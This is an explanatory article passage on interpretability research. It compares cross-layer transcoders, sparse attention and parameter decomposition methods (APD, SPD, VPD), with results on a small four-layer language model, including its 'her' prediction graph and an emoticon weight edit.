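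Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) were trained on both versions of GPT-2 to study how sparsity affects attribution graphs. On average, explaining 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer links and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse version. Calculating which heads carried the edges took minutes per graph instead of hours, because a closed gate contributes exactly zero.

For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the sparse model's graph had 459 features, or 82 after pruning. Five links carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer "small", while in the original model it took more than forty heads to carry that share. Draye and colleagues traced what drove the five links and found that the queries depended mainly on features for words in quotation marks or brackets, and the keys on features for "opposite" and "large".

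The sparse model runs its own attention, so no attention substitute adds errors that could compound with the CLT's. The CLT's errors remain, and the graph for this prompt had a replacement score of 0.82. That score is still computed with the attention patterns held fixed, so it doesn't measure how well the five links' queries and keys are explained.

The graph explains the sparse model, which may reach its answers differently from the original GPT-2. The two models have a similar loss, and training also rewarded the sparse model for matching the original's predictions, but it could still compute those predictions differently. This wouldn't matter to a developer who deployed the sparse model, because the explanation would then be about the model in use. Deploying it seems more realistic than deploying a weight-sparse transformer, because this method starts from an existing model and loses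 little accuracy. However, it leaves the MLPs as dense as before.

### From one prompt to all of them

All three approaches make a graph for one prompt more complete, but none yet explains a language model end to end. Kamath and colleagues warn that their labels for heads, like the "name mover" label in GPT-2 Small, may fit only the kind of prompt under study.

Lorsa's weights are the same for every prompt, which seems to offer a way past this, but there are far more feature pairs without a prompt to narrow them down. If the autoencoder has 100,000 features, a table covering every prompt has 10 billion pairs for each QK part. Many of those entries are probably interference, as in the CLT's table of global weights.

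The Lorsa replacements for Llama-3.1-8B's 32 attention layers contain about 16 billion weights, twice as many as the entire model. Only a small fraction of these weights are active on any token, which keeps individual graphs readable, but someone who wants to understand the whole model has to deal with all of them.

Many researchers still leave attention out. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models plan ahead, freezes the attention patterns and limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, presented at ICML 2026, starts from the premise that the field lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. It looks for small groups of directions in which queries and keys match, such as directions for categories of meaning. These groups could shorten the table of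 pairs if the same groups explain a head's attention across many kinds of text.

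## Splitting the weights of a four-layer language model

Parameter decomposition splits a model's own weights into pieces, whereas transcoders and attention substitutes imitate parts of the model. It judges the pieces by the final output of the whole model, not by how well they reproduce each layer. Goodfire, the interpretability company that developed the recent versions, explains the aim with the example of a "Paris feature". Knowing that a model has such a feature is useful, but we'd learn much more from knowing how the model builds it from simpler parts.

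### From whole-network vectors to small pieces

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors of the same length, called components. A few components must be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each must be simple, meaning that it involves few directions and few layers.

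Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues argue that a single vector can still contain everything the network uses to store that fact. Removing this vector should change the network's output only on inputs that need the fact.

One test of APD used a toy network that approximates x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLP layers. Neurons therefore have to serve several functions at once, and one function can use neurons in both layers. APD found components that mostly matched single functions and included the relevant neurons from both layers. A method that explained each layer separately would have had to find the parts of a function in each layer and then work out that they belonged together. However, more of APD's components mixed two functions than in a one-layer version of the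 test.

APD took too much compute to use on real models, since every component is as large as the network, and its results depended heavily on its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), therefore used much smaller pieces, each a rank-one matrix, which is the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a weight matrix of 768 by 3,072, a piece takes 3,840 numbers, while the full matrix has about 2.4 million. SPD also learns which pieces matter on each input and tests this by removing the others at random. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to a toy transformer with induction heads and to one layer of GPT-2 Small.

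An APD component could span the whole network, but each of the smaller, rank-one pieces lies within a single matrix. The disadvantage is that researchers then have to piece together any mechanism that crosses layers.

### Removing pieces in any combination

In May 2026 Goodfire published a version for whole language models, adversarial parameter decomposition, which it abbreviates to VPD because APD was taken. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

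W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece takes the component of its input along the direction v and outputs that amount in the direction u. The remainder Δ, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can overlap as features in superposition do.

A separate network looks at the model's activations and gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position. The researchers then multiply each piece by

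m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays, while a piece with g = 0 can stay, disappear or shrink to any size in between. The output should remain about the same whatever the values of r. Training also pushes the importances down, so that as few pieces as possible count as necessary.

It would be easier to remove all the unimportant pieces at once and check the output, but this test is too weak. Suppose piece A raises the score of "her" by 5 and piece B lowers it by 5:

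| Piece A | Piece B | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0 |
| removed | removed | 0 |
| removed | kept | −5 |
| kept | removed | +5 |

Removing both pieces doesn't change the model's output, so the claim that neither matters would pass the weak test. But removing only one does change the output. VPD has to mark both as important, because otherwise the combinations in the last two rows would change the output.

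There are far too many combinations to try. SPD drew the values of r at random, which in this example would change the score by about 1.7 on average. VPD also uses an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the values of r that do the most harm, and it would find the change of 5. Bushnaq and colleagues report that without the adversary, training produced decompositions that looked fine under random removal, but some combinations made the model perform worse than random guessing.

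This requirement also rules out lookup tables. A decomposition could have one made-up piece for each training text that produces the right output for that text. It would work perfectly if researchers kept only the relevant piece, much like the table that the cross-layer transcoder learned in place of the two XOR steps. But it fails once any of the irrelevant pieces may also be switched on, because they interfere.

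For the same reason, explanations of different inputs should combine. If the pieces in set S₁ are enough for one text and those in S₂ are enough for another, every piece that is only in S₂ is unimportant for the first text. Switching on both sets should then give the right output for both texts. This is not guaranteed for circuits that researchers find one task at a time.

In practice, nobody wants complete robustness. Suppose 100 unused pieces each have a tiny effect on a score, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. Random values of r typically shift the total by about 0.3, but an adversary that keeps only the positive pieces shifts it by 5. The same gap between typical and worst-case errors made short proofs about small transformers so weak. Bushnaq and colleagues partly avoid this gap in their evaluation by making the adversary use the same r for a piece throughout a batch of texts, so the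 adversary can't adapt to the noise in one text. They don't settle how much robustness is enough, but suggest requiring it for the removals that someone would realistically want to make.

### Ten thousand pieces

The model has four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. The researchers split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into pieces but did not split the embedding. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 stayed in use. On average, 205 of these were important at any one position.

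To measure what the pieces capture, they ran the model without the remainders and compared its loss with the original's:

| Pieces in use | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

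Pretraining compute recovered expresses a loss as the fraction of the original model's training needed to reach it. A figure of 12% means the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training, or roughly 12,000 of its 100,000 steps. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so even the increase from 2.71 to 2.72 leaves 18% of the compute unrecovered.

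The model does better with random removal than with only the important pieces because random removal leaves, on average, half of each piece that has an importance of 0. Bushnaq and colleagues could have trained directly for a low loss with only the important pieces, but they say this would have given almost perfect scores without capturing more of what the model does, for the same reason that a lookup table would.

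The only other figure they found for comparison is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD's 8% to 27% covers all the layers, which is harder, but the model is tiny. The measure also depends on how efficiently each model was trained, so the two results are difficult to compare.

The model does worse when the adversary chooses which of the pieces marked as unimportant to remove. The researchers measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8, so by 160 steps the model is much worse than uniform guessing. Some of this may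 be the harmless noise described above. But Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is achievable, and they don't know whether the present amount is enough for explanations to combine.

The decomposition is also long. Each piece takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so the 9,972 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. The description is much shorter for a single input, where 205 pieces contain less than 3% as many numbers as the original matrices. But identifying those 205 requires the network that predicts importance, which has about 540 million parameters based on its published dimensions, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Researchers can't interpret this network, though they can check its predictions by removing pieces.

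### Against transcoders, on equal terms

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on this model and used each method to replace all four MLPs at once. VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active parts, however they counted the parts. This comparison favours VPD, because transcoders don't normally train on the model's final output.

They therefore retrained the transcoders on the final output too. This requires a choice about what each transcoder reads. It can read the vectors of the original model, or vectors that already contain the errors of the transcoders before it. The third option is to train with only one MLP replaced at a time. The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders when the test matched their training and when it didn't:

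| Training | Matching test | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| On the original model's vectors | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| On vectors with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| One MLP at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders now outperform VPD when the test matches their training, and VPD does better only when the test differs from it.

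In the first row, the transcoders were accurate on the original vectors and failed badly on the altered ones, so an ε measured on the original vectors can be far too low. The second row shows the opposite problem, with transcoders that work poorly on the original vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that a transcoder trained on faulty vectors learns to correct the earlier transcoders' errors as well as to imitate its MLP, and the original vectors have no such errors to correct. In the third row, replacing four MLPs degrades the model somewhat more than four times as much as replacing one, so the combined effect of the errors is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

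VPD probably avoids this because each version of the model it runs during training is missing a different random or harmful set of pieces, so each layer must work with many kinds of altered input. The pieces are also parts of the original matrices and pass through the original nonlinearities, which limits how much their computation can differ from the original model's.

### Whether the pieces are the right ones

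When transcoders get more features, they tend to split broad ones into several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times the usual number of pieces, and the number in use stayed about the same. They also compared small decompositions with larger ones. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% of pieces for VPD. This comparison is less convincing than the first result, because VPD's pieces often have no close match at all in another run.

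The decomposition changes when the researchers repeat it from different random starting points. They matched each piece from one run to the most similar piece in another and averaged the similarities, where 1 would mean that the runs match exactly. Whole pieces scored 0.28. Their write directions alone scored 0.48, compared with 0.81 for the outputs of per-layer transcoders under their usual training. Transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.44, so the training objective explains much of that difference. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, one piece from one run is weak evidence about the units the model really uses.

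VPD's clearest advantage is that it treats attention the same way as MLPs, with far fewer query-key pairs than autoencoder features give. In the second layer of this model, VPD found 15 live pieces in the query matrix and 48 in the key matrix. That layer's attention scores on every text therefore come mainly from 720 pairs (15 × 48), though each pair's strength varies with the head and the distance between tokens.

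One pair attends to recent tokens, especially the previous one. Both of its pieces are important at more than 96% of positions and have substantial weights in several heads. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing other query pieces made little difference. So a single short description covers a behaviour that several heads share. But pieces that are important almost everywhere are difficult for the method, because it distinguishes mechanisms by when they matter. In the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter expected the method to work poorly if a layer used many circuits on every token.

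### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the pieces and learned new importances for this prediction alone, with the adversary still searching for harmful combinations. This left 150 pieces, which they joined into an attribution graph. They followed the two strongest paths to the output:

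1. Two pieces in the first MLP respond to "princess". A value piece and an output piece in the last attention layer then carry something like "female" to the position of "lost". Removing this output piece from the model changes its top prediction to "his".
2. Pieces in the first MLP respond to the verb "lost" and activate two pieces in the third MLP, which raise the scores of object pronouns.

When the researchers learned the importances without random or adversarial removal, they got a graph of just six pieces, almost exactly the main pieces on these two paths. It looks like an excellent explanation:

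| Probability of "her" | 6 pieces | 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Only these pieces | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Others shrunk at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Others shrunk by the adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces predict "her" after "The lady lost" more confidently than the full model does, but the last row shows that they leave out most of the relevant computation. Someone who checked only the output would mistake this graph for the circuit. According to the researchers, the pieces raise the score of "her" but don't suppress other parts of the model that would predict something else. In the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they say that this casts doubt on the subnetworks that most other methods find.

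The criticism seems right for claims that a circuit is complete, though a small circuit can still identify the main route. The larger graph is hardly an explanation yet, because the researchers describe its two main paths and don't attempt to understand the rest, and the adversary can still lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. The same procedure for "The prince lost his crown" gave 160 pieces, of which 95 also appear at the same positions in the princess graph, which is encouraging for efforts to combine explanations of single prompts.

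The graph also leaves out the functions that connect the pieces, so one can't compute the output from it. Several pieces may feed the same neuron, and the neuron's response to one piece depends on the others. Bushnaq and colleagues have early evidence that these interactions are simpler than they could be, and plan to study them further.

### Editing the emoticons

Because the pieces are parts of the weights, researchers can test their interpretation of a piece by editing it. They chose a piece in the third MLP that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its read direction and changed its write direction to point strongly towards the token "o". The model then predicted a surprised face, ":o", for emoticons, while its predictions after other colons stayed mostly the same.

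Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a small addition to the weights. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They call the example cherry-picked, since the model has several pieces that deal almost only with emoticons. The result is therefore modest as a way of editing models. It is better evidence that the label fits the piece, because the label predicted what a new write direction would do.

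### Assembling mechanisms that cross layers

To find pieces in different matrices that belong to the same mechanism, Bushnaq and colleagues start with every piece on its own and repeatedly merge groups. For k groups, each use of a group costs

log₂ k + α × (number of pieces in the group)

The first term is the number of bits needed to name the group, and the second penalizes its size. Merging two pieces that are always important together means one name replaces two at every use, but merging two that are rarely important together is wasteful because it brings in pieces that aren't needed. One of the resulting groups has a piece in the second attention layer and two in the third, and all three respond mainly to opening angle brackets.

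The researchers rarely used these groups, partly because single pieces were already fairly easy to interpret, and they did not tune α carefully. The method also considers only pieces that are important at the same token position. An induction head needs a key at one position and a query at a later one, so its parts might never end up in the same group.

In 2026 *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* proposed another way to group SPD's pieces. The method measures how strongly the importances of two pieces correlate across inputs, links the pieces in a graph, and divides the graph into clusters. It recovered the known circuits of synthetic models. In small language models, it found clusters spanning several layers that seem to track features such as a text's main characters or the tense of its verbs. The paper rightly treats these as hypotheses to test later by intervention,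 since two pieces may be important together because one feeds the other or because the same kind of text requires both.

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner, working at Goodfire, kept the decompositions fixed and changed only the measure of similarity between pieces. Joint activity recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks better than a measure based on output gradients, which Mayner had predicted would work best. Joint activity also outperformed two alternatives on the 67-million-parameter model, where nobody knows the correct grouping.

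### Larger models

The announcement of VPD, as narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The computation required may be a serious obstacle. Decomposing the small model took a quarter as many tokens as training it, but the network that predicts importance is eight times as large as the model. If computation grows with parameters times tokens, training that network took about twice as much computation as training the language model, not counting the adversary's extra runs.

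Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using better adversaries and better ways of predicting importance. They also suggest decomposing a model for only a narrow range of texts, which might take much less compute. In the October 2026 version of their paper, they still listed going beyond 67 million parameters as future work.
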